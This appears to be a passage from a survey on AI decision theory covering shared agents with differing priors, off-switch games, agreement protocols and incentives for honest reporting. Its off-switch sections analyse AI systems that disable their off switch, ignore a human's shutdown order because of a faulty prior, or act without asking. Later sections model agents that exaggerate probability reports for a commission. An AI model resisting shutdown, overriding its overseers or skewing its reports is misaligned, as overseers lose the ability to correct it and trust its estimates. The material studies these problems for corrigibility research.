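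The critic also doubted that two agents could both have well-defined beliefs about each other. Others in the discussion pointed out that they can, even without a common prior, as long as they agree on the set of possible states. Clifton noted that separately built systems might not agree even on that, and could understand their encounter as two different games. The target might mistake a demand for an opening offer when the threatener meant it as final, and an agreed prior over commitment would then help neither of them.

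## Sharing an AI agent and deferring to a human

Two developers who build one AI system together avoid a conflict between separate systems, but they still have to decide whose interests it should favour when they disagree. The best rule depends on whether they disagree because they have different information or different priors. The same distinction matters for an owner who wants her AI agent to let her stop it.

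### One agent for two owners

Harsanyi also proved that if several people share a prior, an agent whose policy is Pareto optimal for them maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that stay fixed whatever the agent observes. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that fixed weights are not enough when the priors differ. The result first appeared in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), and Critch and Russell wrote a further version with Nishant Desai in 2018.

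In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects

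0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

so both prefer this policy to splitting.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. Let r be the weight on Alice's utility and 1 − r the weight on Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. So whatever the colour, Alice gets everything if r is above 2/3, Bob gets everything if r is below 1/3, and they share if r is between the two. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could break the tie by colour, but either Alice or Bob would still expect no more than 20.

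Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal agent must use each owner's own beliefs to judge what is good for that owner, and must adjust the weights as it goes:

new weight = starting weight × probability the owner's prior gave to what the agent has seen

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the new weights are 0.45 and 0.05. Alice's share of the total weight is then 0.9, which is above 2/3, so the robot gives her the whole cake. If each had been only 60% sure, her share of the weight would be 0.6 and the robot would split the cake. Both would prefer that, because the bet would then be worth only 18 to each, less than the split.

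This works like the odds rule. The agent behaves as if it were unsure which owner's beliefs about the world are true, and it gives more weight to the owner whose beliefs predict better. When the owners share a prior, they give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their weights never changes and Harsanyi's theorem follows as a special case.

Over many observations the shift can become very large. Suppose two firms share a purchasing agent. One is certain that a supplier delivers on time 80% of the time, and the other is certain that the figure is 60%. If 24 of the next 30 deliveries are on time, the first firm's share of the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.94. The agent will then favour that firm in almost every conflict between them, including those unrelated to deliveries.

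Critch and Russell hope that deals of this kind will persuade rival countries to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build separate ones. They note that the owners must remain willing to honour the contract after it has settled their bets. This condition is demanding because a country that had lost most of its influence over the shared system would have good reason to leave and build its own.

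### When the owners have different information

The theorem assumes that the owners know each other's priors and, knowing them, don't want to revise their own. Now suppose that Alice and Bob both started at 1/2, and each received a tip about the colour from a separate source that is right 90% of the time. Alice's source said red and Bob's said green. Their estimates are the same as before, but the tips cancel out:

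9:1 × 1:9 = 1:1

Once they compare estimates, both return to 1/2. The bet is now worth 15 to each, so they would rather split the cake for 20. If they had already programmed the robot to settle the bet, both would want to cancel it. As in the dice game, they may not need to compare estimates, because Alice can infer from Bob's willingness to bet on green that his tip contradicted hers.

In this case the robot should collect both tips, form one estimate from them and keep the weights unchanged. Shifting the weights would penalize whichever owner happened to receive the misleading tip.

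### Agreeing to a bet that both cannot win

Even when the priors really differ, it is not obvious that the robot should help its owners bet against each other. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two trades. In one, two people swap an apple for a banana because their tastes differ. In the other, Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the probability at 2/3 and Bill at 1/3. The two trades have the same mathematical form, and everyone involved welcomes them. But at least one of Ann and Bill must be wrong about oil, which is not true of the people swapping fruit.

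Gilboa and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test for an improvement. Everyone must prefer the change, and there must also be a single belief under which everyone would still prefer it, though nobody has to hold that belief. For example, Agnes gives her start-up a 0.9 chance of success but doesn't want to risk the $1 million it needs. Barry thinks the chance is only 0.3, but he is happy to take risks and offers the money for half the profit. The deal passes the test because both would still want it if Barry shared Agnes's estimate.

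The robot's policy fails the test because no single probability of red would make both Alice and Bob prefer it to splitting. If both gave red a probability of q, the policy would be worth 30q to Alice and 30(1 − q) to Bob. Alice would prefer it only if q were above 2/3, and Bob only if q were below 1/3.

The objection is strong in this example because the bet is wasteful. Whatever the colour, one owner gets 30 and the other gets nothing, when they could have had 20 each. But the test is about which deals an outsider should approve of, whereas Critch and Russell wanted to know which deals the owners will sign. A mediator between two rival countries might knowingly offer them a bet if the alternative was an arms race.

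The test also depends on what probabilities are. Some economists regard them as just part of a mathematical description of a person's choices. On that view, there is no important difference between the oil bet and the fruit trade. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent, but point out that people criticise one another's probabilities and ask experts for better ones, which they rarely do with tastes. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the test may be too narrow for people who aren't Bayesian.

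### Beliefs that look like preferences

Since choices alone don't separate probabilities from utilities, as noted earlier, a robot that learns about its owners by watching them choose may be unable to tell a bet from a difference in taste. Suppose Alice values a ticket for the cake if it is red nine times as highly as a ticket for the cake if it is green. There are at least two explanations:

| | Probability of red | Value of a red cake | Value of a green cake | Value of the red ticket | Value of the green ticket |
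|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She expects red | 0.9 | 30 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| She likes red | 0.5 | 54 | 6 | 27 | 3 |

A robot that promises her the cake when it is red is placing a bet for her if she expects red, but only satisfying her taste if she likes red.

Showing her evidence and watching her choose again won't settle the question. If the evidence is nine times as likely when the cake is green, both versions of Alice will value the two tickets equally. Offering tickets that pay money works better, because only the Alice who expects red will prefer the red one. But this assumes money is worth the same to her whatever the colour, which her choices can't confirm either. The robot could also ask her what she expects.

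*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lets a person's utility depend on the state of the world in this way. It adds that, from preferences alone, an AI can learn how a person ranks the options but not the exact utilities behind the ranking.

An AI that mistakes a belief for a preference can do harm later. Suppose an order is worth 10 to the buyer if it arrives on time and −12 if it is late. She puts the probability of on-time delivery at 0.5, expects to lose 1, and declines. Her agent puts it at 0.8 and assumes that she does too. To explain her refusal, it concludes that a late delivery would cost her at least 40. On a later order that both think has an even chance of arriving on time, the agent would be willing to pay 25 for a courier who guarantees punctual delivery, while she would pay no more than 11.

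### The off-switch game

An AI also has to interpret a person's choice when she tells it to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know what a particular action is worth to her. The robot can act immediately, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

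Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. The robot's options are worth

acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better because the human blocks the action exactly when it would be harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

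If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

so the robot defers only while e is below 0.4. With these stakes, a robot that thinks an action is probably good defers as long as the human's chance of error is smaller than its own probability that the action is bad. For a human who errs 10% of the time, this gives:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot's choice |
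|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.80 | 6 | 7 | Defer |
| 0.90 | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | Act |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

σ² × (how steeply her chance of approving rises with the action's value) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

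The first factor in brackets is an average over the robot's belief. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is less certain, and less reason when it sees the human's choices as nearly random. Less deference can be appropriate because, as they point out, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

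An AI agent's incentive to defer to a human can be very small. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear the answer. With these values, about a 1.2% chance of confusing yes with no is enough to make it book without asking.

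Neth also questions whether an AI would want the information. Deferring is guaranteed to be worthwhile only for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn something that could mislead it. Because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, a sophisticated AI would have reason to doubt that it will always update correctly.

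### An AI with the wrong prior

In the last row of the table, the robot acts without asking because it is 95% sure that the action is good. If it has evidence for this that the human lacks, she would want it to act. But if it has seen nothing and 0.95 is just its prior, and the true frequency of good outcomes in such cases is 0.6, then acting is worth 2 and deferring would have been worth 5. The robot's overconfidence then keeps her from using the off switch when she would benefit from having it.

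Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that nature draws the human's utility from the robot's prior, and leave errors in the model to future work. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines such errors in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the system values the −50 outcome at +54.

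A system with this error takes the risky action whatever the human says. The −50 outcome happens 5% of the time, which takes 2.5 off the expected value of the game. She can never earn more than 2, so she expects to lose overall. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty system treats her order as evidence about which case it is in and calculates that the risky action is better in both.

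Carey's example uses a faulty reward function, but he writes that a wrong prior would cause the same problems "with trivial modification". For instance, a robot might start out 99.9% sure that an action is good, while the human errs 5% of the time. Her "no" is 19 times as likely if the action is bad as if it is good. It lowers the robot's odds from 999:1 to about 53:1, so the robot is still about 98% sure that the action is good and would rather go ahead.

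A prior can also persist when the human makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an AI can't become certain of a person's goal from an action that would be optimal under either of two goals. Suppose the action is the only optimal one for her real goal and one of two optimal actions for the other. If she picks at random among optimal actions, she is only twice as likely to choose this one under her real goal as under the other. An AI that gave her real goal a probability of 0.5 would raise it to 0.67, while one that started at 0.1 would reach only 0.18.

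*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty, and recommends against building AI systems with models that ignore uncertainty. But Carey's faulty system is uncertain about what the human wants and still ignores her, because it is certain of the sign. Uncertainty helps only if the prior gives some probability to the mistake the designers actually made.

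Carey suggests that shutdown should depend on something simpler than a correct prior, such as one small verified module. If programmers hard-code the system to obey a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, which gives her an expected gain of 0.9. This works only if the system can't avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works, and the faulty system will avoid them if it can.

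*The Oversight Game* (2025) instead has an AI learn from rewards when to act and when to ask. The off-switch game is a special case, but here the AI asks because of the rewards it has learned to expect, even if it isn't uncertain about human values. Deference therefore depends on training the AI with suitable rewards rather than on a good prior over those values.

When there are several AI agents, one agent's bad prior may be enough to defeat the switch. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the game to two autonomous agents, which may have joint or individual beliefs about the game they are playing and about how rational the human is. Suppose either agent could carry out the action in the table above. If one is 60% sure the action is good and the other is 95% sure, the first will wait for permission but the second will go ahead.

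### An AI with private information

An AI can also have good reasons to act without asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave the human and the AI a common prior and the same goals, but different private information. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one of them, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

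| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. Running the code would be worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is 1.

The AI does better if it runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 7/4. Asking about legacy code does harm, because the human would approve it only on version 2.0, where it doesn't work. So an AI that shares her goals and her prior should sometimes act without asking, even if she is perfectly rational.

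Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make all the decisions. When neither side does, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant of the example with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks before running code. If she can see the whole number, the best policy is for the AI to run one type of code without asking. She gives up some control, but the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the AI send a limited number of messages can make it defer less.

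If the AI can report everything it has seen, it can always defer without losing anything. In the file-deletion example, it would tell the human which code it had, she would run the code only when it worked, and the average payoff would be 2. A full report would also let her distinguish the AI with legacy code from the robot whose wrong prior made it 99.9% sure from the start, because only the AI with legacy code has an observation to show her.

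## When an AI's reported estimate can be taken at face value

An AI agent that has read thousands of documents can seldom pass on everything it has seen. A buyer who asks it about a delivery usually gets a probability, say 0.8, and the easiest response is to adopt that number. She is right to do so if the report is unbiased for her, meaning that her own probability after hearing it equals the number reported.

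A player can take an AI agent's reported estimate at face value if the two share a prior and the agent knows everything relevant that she knows, conditions on its evidence correctly, and reports the result honestly.

To see why, let P be the shared prior and E the event that the order arrives on time. Let C be the buyer's cell, the set of states she considers possible before she hears the agent. If the agent knows everything she knows, its own cells divide hers more finely, so C is made up of whole cells of the agent's. Let D₁, D₂ and so on be the ones in which it would report 0.8. Because it conditions correctly and reports honestly, for each of them

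P(E ∩ Dⱼ) = 0.8 × P(Dⱼ)

When the buyer hears 0.8, she is left with exactly the cells in which the AI would report 0.8. The probability is 0.8 in each of these cells, so adding up over them gives her 0.8 as well. The proof of Aumann's theorem uses the same addition, but here she needs to hear the number only once.

She may know things the agent doesn't, such as the colour of the lorry, as long as they wouldn't change her estimate once she had heard the agent's.

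### When the user knows something the AI does not

Suppose the buyer and her agent share a prior of 0.5 that a delivery will arrive on time. Her phone call to the supplier alone raises her estimate to 0.6. The agent has seen only shipping data, which raise its estimate to 0.8. If the call and the data are independent given the outcome, her evidence favours on-time delivery by 3:2 and the agent's by 4:1. Together they favour it by 6:1, a probability of 0.857.

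That is higher than either estimate. Averaging them would give 0.7, which would leave her less confident than the agent even though she has further evidence that points the same way.

If the call had gone badly and put her at 0.4, the combined odds would have been 4 × 2/3, or 8:3, a probability of 0.727. The agent doesn't know how the call went. By its own estimate, the chance that it went well is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so it expects her to end up, on average, at

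0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.727 = 0.8

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson points out how odd this looks compared with ordinary conversation. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him her estimate is 90%. Most people in her place would be pleased if he moved to 10% or 15%. If they share a prior, she should expect him to move to 90% on average, whatever he knows. The agent's report is therefore right on average over everything the buyer might have learned, but biased given what she actually learned.

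### Correcting for a known prior

Now suppose the agent's prior odds are 2:1, while hers are still even. Its report of 4:1 then contains evidence of only 2:1. By the odds rule given at the start, she should divide the report by the agent's prior odds and multiply the result by her own 3:2, which gives 3:1, or a probability of 0.75.

The same correction works for any number of outcomes. For each outcome she calculates

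her old probability × (the agent's reported probability ÷ the agent's prior probability)

and then scales the results so that they sum to 1.

The correction assumes that she and the agent agree on what the evidence means, and this is easier to get wrong than it looks. Suppose an order can be late because of a storm or because of a strike. The buyer and her agent both think it has an even chance of being on time, but the agent worries about storms and she worries about strikes. The agent then reads a forecast of clear weather. They agree on how likely such a forecast is in each of the three cases:

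| | On time | Late, storm | Late, strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a clear forecast | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Agent's prior | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Agent's posterior | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buyer's prior | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| What her posterior should be | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

If the agent tells her only that on-time delivery has a probability of 0.8, she will divide out its even prior and move from 0.5 to 0.8. She should hardly move, because clear weather does nothing to rule out a strike. The two agree on what the forecast implies about storms and about strikes, but not on what it implies about lateness as a whole, because they expect different causes of lateness. If the agent reports all three probabilities, the correction gives her the right answer, 0.52.

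If the buyer and the agent disagree about the evidence itself, as they did earlier over the accuracy of reviews, division cannot correct the estimate, and the buyer has to see what the agent saw. Aaronson notes that a common prior would settle these disagreements too, since it includes probabilities for every way of weighing evidence and even of reading an ambiguous sentence. Sharing only a prior about the supplier is a much weaker condition.

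### Evidence that the AI has selected

Asking to see the evidence creates a new problem, because the agent must choose what to show. Suppose three carriers have commented independently on the order. Each comment is positive with probability 3/4 if the order will be on time and 1/4 if it will be late. The agent shows the buyer one comment, a positive one if there is any. If she takes a positive comment at face value, she moves from even odds to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. But the probability that at least one of the three comments is positive is 63/64 if the order will be on time and 37/64 if it will be late, so her odds should be 63:37, a probability of 0.63.

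Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study systems that select a few facts about a case for a person to consider. They call a reader naive if the reader updates on the facts shown but ignores why the system chose them, and sophisticated if the reader takes the choice into account. In their main model, the facts are true and the system and the person share the same objective, yet a selection rule that is best for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. For example, an agent might use its choice as a code, showing the warehouse record when it predicts punctual delivery and the port record when it predicts a delay. A buyer who knew the code would learn the agent's forecast, but one who considered only the contents of the records could be badly misled.

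Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive users, partly because the best choice for sophisticated ones can be too hard to compute. They tried this with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the error by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than price. More information can hurt when people fill in or combine facts using a simplified picture of how they are related.

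### Calibration and the user's own cases

An agent may also misjudge its evidence. If it finds the same shipping notice on two websites and counts it twice, it treats 4:1 evidence as 16:1 and reports 0.94 instead of 0.8. A user with a long record of the agent's estimates could discover that orders given 0.94 arrive on time only 80% of the time, and could then read 0.94 as 0.8 without knowing what caused the error.

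However, a calibrated report can still be biased for her. Suppose that of 100 orders to which the agent gives 0.8, 80 arrive on time. She knows which 20 of the orders include a part that often fails inspection, but the agent can't see this. Of those 20, 8 arrive on time, and of the other 80, 72 do. She should therefore estimate 0.4 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. She shouldn't believe 0.8 for any order, although someone who knew nothing about the part could take every report at face value. Similarly, in the four-state example, two calibrated agents should not have adopted each other's opening estimates.

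An agent's calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the developer tested the agent on orders of which half arrived on time. An encouraging notice preceded 80% of the on-time deliveries and 20% of the late ones, so the agent learned to report 0.8 after such a notice. But the buyer deals in scarce parts, and only 20% of her orders arrive on time. Of 1,000 such orders, 200 will be on time, 160 of them after an encouraging notice. The other 800 will be late, also with 160 after an encouraging notice. Since only half of the orders with an encouraging notice arrive on time, she should put the probability at 0.5 when the agent reports 0.8.

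She can correct for this as she would for a prior, by dividing out the developer's base rate and multiplying by her own, which gives 1:4 × 4:1 = 1:1. This works only if notices are as reliable for scarce parts as they were in the test. If suppliers of scarce parts send encouraging notices to everyone, she needs new data.

Using an AI system can itself change the mix of cases it receives. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who learns which patients the AI understands well and changes what she proposes to it. The new cases then no longer resemble the ones its developers used to calibrate it.

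In this scheme, the doctor first lists the diagnoses she finds plausible, and the AI removes some and adds others. The AI must keep the true diagnosis at a chosen rate when her list contains it, and add it at a chosen rate when her list does not. If both rates are 90%, the final list contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time, whether or not her list did. One version adjusts its thresholds after each outcome to cope with changing cases. The guarantee accounts for what the doctor knows only to the extent that it affects whether her list was right. She might still recognise a kind of patient for whom the final list is usually wrong.

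### Agreement through conversation

If the buyer knows things the agent doesn't, she can tell it her estimate and let it answer. Two agents with a common prior always agree eventually if they keep exchanging estimates, but the older bounds on how long this takes grow with the number of cells in their partitions. Aaronson found that the conversation needn't take too long, though he had first suspected that its length might keep honest people from agreeing.

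He asks how many messages two agents must exchange before their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The answer is at most

1 ÷ (δε²)

however much each of them knows. To agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4, they need no more than 64 messages. To agree within 0.1 with probability 0.9, they need no more than 1,000.

The proof tracks the square of the latest estimate, averaged over all states under the shared prior. When one agent announces an estimate, the other's revised estimate equals it on average but varies around it, so the average square rises by exactly the average squared gap between the two. As long as that gap exceeds ε with probability δ or more, each message raises the average square by more than δε². Since estimates lie between 0 and 1, the average square can't exceed 1, so the probability of a gap larger than ε must fall below δ before 1/(δε²)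 messages have passed.

The messages can be very short. Aaronson has the agents imagine an onlooker who hears the conversation but has no private information. Each agent then says only whether its own estimate is well above, well below or close to the onlooker's. The agents still need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages.

Computation is a harder obstacle. Real agents can't calculate exact posteriors over a huge number of states, so Aaronson lets them estimate by sampling and add a little noise to their messages. They can then imitate perfect Bayesians so well that a referee who saw their knowledge and the transcript could hardly tell the difference. But this takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a billion, and Aaronson accepts that the procedure isn't practical.

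The probability 1 − δ is calculated under the agents' shared prior. If the truth lies among states they both thought extremely unlikely, we can prove little about how fast they will agree. The theorem shows only that both agents expect to agree when they start talking.

### Calibration in place of a common prior

A buyer who deals with the same agent every day could check its record without knowing its prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* builds on this with a condition called conversation calibration. On days when the buyer last put the chance of on-time delivery at 0.6 and the agent then answers 0.8, the order should arrive on time 80% of the time. The same match between answer and frequency must hold for every other pair of estimates, in every round, and for the buyer's answers to the agent. If estimates are given in tenths, this means checking 121 pairs per round.

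Suppose she says 0.6 on a number of days, the agent answers 0.8, and the orders arrive on time 80% of the time. Her average squared error on those days is

0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20

and the agent's is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

The difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap between 0.6 and 0.8. Whenever a calibrated answer differs from the previous estimate by more than ε, the average squared error on those days falls by more than ε². The error can't fall below zero, so on all but a fraction δ of days the two estimates agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This is the same as Aaronson's bound, but the derivation doesn't use a prior.

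Conversation calibration makes a report nearly unbiased for its user. Once the agent has received her estimate of 0.6, its answer already accounts for the information in that number. She can adopt the answer if the number reflects everything relevant she knows, but not if she also knows about the faulty part and her 0.6 didn't reveal it.

The paper gives an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever it talks to. The human must meet the condition too, but the method can't be applied to a person. Bayesians with a correct prior would meet the condition automatically, but it is less demanding than that, because each party's answers need to be right only on average given the last two numbers, not given the whole conversation. Both parties also need many days of practice, must learn the outcome each day, and must act in good faith.

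People who find probabilities awkward can exchange recommended actions instead. A doctor might name the test she would order, and the model might name the test it rates best for her aims. They agree when, by each one's estimates, the other's choice is at most ε worse than its own. On all but a fraction δ of days, they agree within 1/(εδ) rounds, regardless of how many outcomes the doctor has to consider.

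Parties can still agree without having used all their knowledge. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) look for conditions under which agreement does mean that they have used it all. This fails in cases like the one described at the start, where neither party's evidence was any use without the other's. Both parties said 1/2 and stopped, although comparing their evidence would have settled the matter.

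Collina and colleagues rule this out with what they call a weak learning condition. It requires that if some rule using both parties' data predicts better than a constant guess, then some rule using only one party's data also does, even if only slightly.

Linear rules meet the condition. A linear rule beats a constant guess only if it is correlated with the outcome, and a weighted sum of the two parties' data can't be correlated with the outcome unless at least one party's data are. So if delays depend on the warehouse backlog plus the queue at the port, and the buyer watches the warehouse while the agent watches the port, the estimates they reach by talking can be as accurate as the best linear rule that uses both sets of data. This also requires each party to do at least as well as any linear rule based on its own data, on the days when it gives a particular answer to a particular estimate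 from the other. For two Bayesians with a common and correct prior, agreement alone guarantees accuracy at least as good as the best linear rule. The guarantee doesn't extend to delays that happen only when exactly one of the two places is busy.

### Nayebi's analysis without a common prior

These protocols need a long series of similar cases. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks instead what it would take for humans and AI systems with different priors to agree on a set of questions by talking. For two agents and one question with D possible states, his upper bound on the number of messages is of the order of

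D + 1 ÷ (ε²δ²)

The first term covers the conversation the agents need to reach a common prior, and the second, which comes from Aaronson's work, covers the conversation after that. To reach a common prior, the agents exchange estimates and rule out states until they find one that fits what they both believe, and then they adopt it. At worst they must continue until they can tell every state from every other, which is why D appears in the first term. A question that depends on thirty yes-or-no facts has over a billion states.

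As described earlier, a common prior that appears only because the agents have learned more needn't reconcile the views they started with.

The proof also relies on the lemma that, as long as agents disagree, one of them will soon hear something that rules out a state. This is plausible while they have private information to share, but it seems to fail in the simplest case, where a buyer and an agent know the same facts but start from priors of 0.5 and 0.8. Each can predict what the other will say, so their messages rule out nothing and the gap remains. The upper bound therefore seems to apply only where sharing private information can close the gap.

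Nayebi also proves lower bounds on the number of bits needed to reach agreement. If each bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of two states only by a limited factor, the worst case requires a number of bits proportional to D times the distance between the priors. The requirement also grows with the number of questions and the square of the number of agents. From this he concludes that people should seek agreement with AI systems on a small set of objectives and concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety.

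For agents with limited computing power, the bound is exponential in D. Even two agents who share a prior and need to agree only within 1/2 with probability 1/2 might need a number of calculations with about 19 trillion digits. That figure is an upper bound for one procedure, which also requires the agents to pass for perfect Bayesians. Other ways of reaching agreement may need less computation, and the calibration protocols avoid most of it because they don't require agents to imitate perfect Bayesians.

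Nayebi presents his model as a best case in several respects. The agents know one another's information partitions, and the limited ones can sample from each other's priors. All the agents also report what they believe, and he notes that strategic misreporting could only make agreement harder.

### Paying for honest probabilities

If the buyer can reward her agent after the outcome is known, she can give it a reason to be honest. Suppose it reports r and pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the order is on time and r² if it is late. This is the quadratic score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If the agent believes p, it expects to pay

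p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the other is smallest when r = p. An agent that believes 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.16 if it reports 0.8, 0.20 if it reports 1, and 0.25 if it reports 0.5. A scoring rule is called proper if an honest report always gives the best expected score, as it does here.

Many natural scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty were just the distance between the report and the outcome. An agent that believed 0.8 and reported r would have an expected penalty of 0.8 × (1 − r) + 0.2 × r, or 0.8 − 0.6r. It would do best to report 1, and so would any agent that believed more than 0.5.

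A proper score ensures honest reporting only if the agent cares about nothing else that its report affects. Suppose the agent also gains 0.2 × r from reporting r, perhaps because a higher estimate leads the buyer to order more and it earns a commission. Its best report becomes p + 0.1, so it reports 0.9 when it believes 0.8. If the buyer knows the size of the commission, she can subtract 0.1 from any report below 1, but a report of 1 could come from any belief of 0.9 or more. If she doesn't know the size, she can't undo the exaggeration.

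A bonus that depends on a single decision distorts reports of beliefs just below the decision's threshold. Suppose the buyer places an order whenever the report is at least 0.75, and the agent receives 0.04 when she does. An agent that believes 0.6 loses only 0.15² = 0.0225 in expected score by reporting 0.75, which is less than the bonus, so it reports 0.75. Every other agent with a belief between 0.55 and 0.75 does the same. If such beliefs are evenly spread, the average belief behind a report of 0.75 is about 0.65. Making the score a hundred times as large would limit the lying to beliefs between 0.73 and 0.75, but someone has to be able to offer rewards that large. A developer who trains a model partly on accuracy and partly on users' approval faces the same trade-off if users approve of confident answers.

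The buyer must also be able to observe the outcome. If she cancels every order that gets a low estimate, she will never learn which of them would have arrived on time, so she can't penalise the agent for excessive pessimism. An honest report still gives only the agent's posterior. Scoring doesn't remove an unusual prior, though over many cases the agent will score worse than it would have with a better prior.

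### Cheap talk

Often nobody scores the report. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of advice, now called cheap talk, in 1982. In their best-known example, adapted here, the agent's probability p is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The buyer's payoff rises as her estimate gets closer to p, while the agent's payoff rises as her estimate gets closer to p + 0.1. Both know this, and the agent can report anything without penalty.

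The agent wants her to believe a probability 0.1 higher than its own estimate, p. If she took its reports at face value, it would add 0.1 to each, and if she subtracted 0.1, it would add 0.2. She therefore can't trust an exact report, but she can trust a vague one. Suppose the agent says only "low" when p is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. She then estimates 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. An agent with p at 0.3 would like her to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no preference between the two reports. Agents with a lower p prefer to say "low" and those with a higher p prefer to say "high", so both report truthfully.

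With a desired exaggeration of b, the agent can convey n different ranges only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1:

| Exaggeration the agent wants | Most ranges it can convey |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

A single range means the buyer learns nothing. Even an agent that wants her to be one percentage point too optimistic can credibly distinguish at most seven ranges of probability. If it reports 0.83, she should treat the second digit as uninformative. There is always an equilibrium in which the agent reports at random and she ignores it, so the table gives the most she can learn.

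### Competing AI advisers

A buyer who can't trust one adviser may do better with several whose interests differ. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults medical AI systems made or sponsored by drug companies. Each system's objective is partly to help patients recover, but also to get her to prescribe its own company's drug.

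Suppose there are two such systems, and each values a prescription at the patient's benefit plus 0.2 if the drug is its own. Whichever drug the doctor chooses, the average of their valuations is the patient's benefit plus 0.1. Adding 0.1 to every option doesn't change their order, so the average ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor does, although neither system does. More generally, the paper assumes that some weighted combination of the advisers' utilities, with no negative weights, is close to the user's utility plus a constant.

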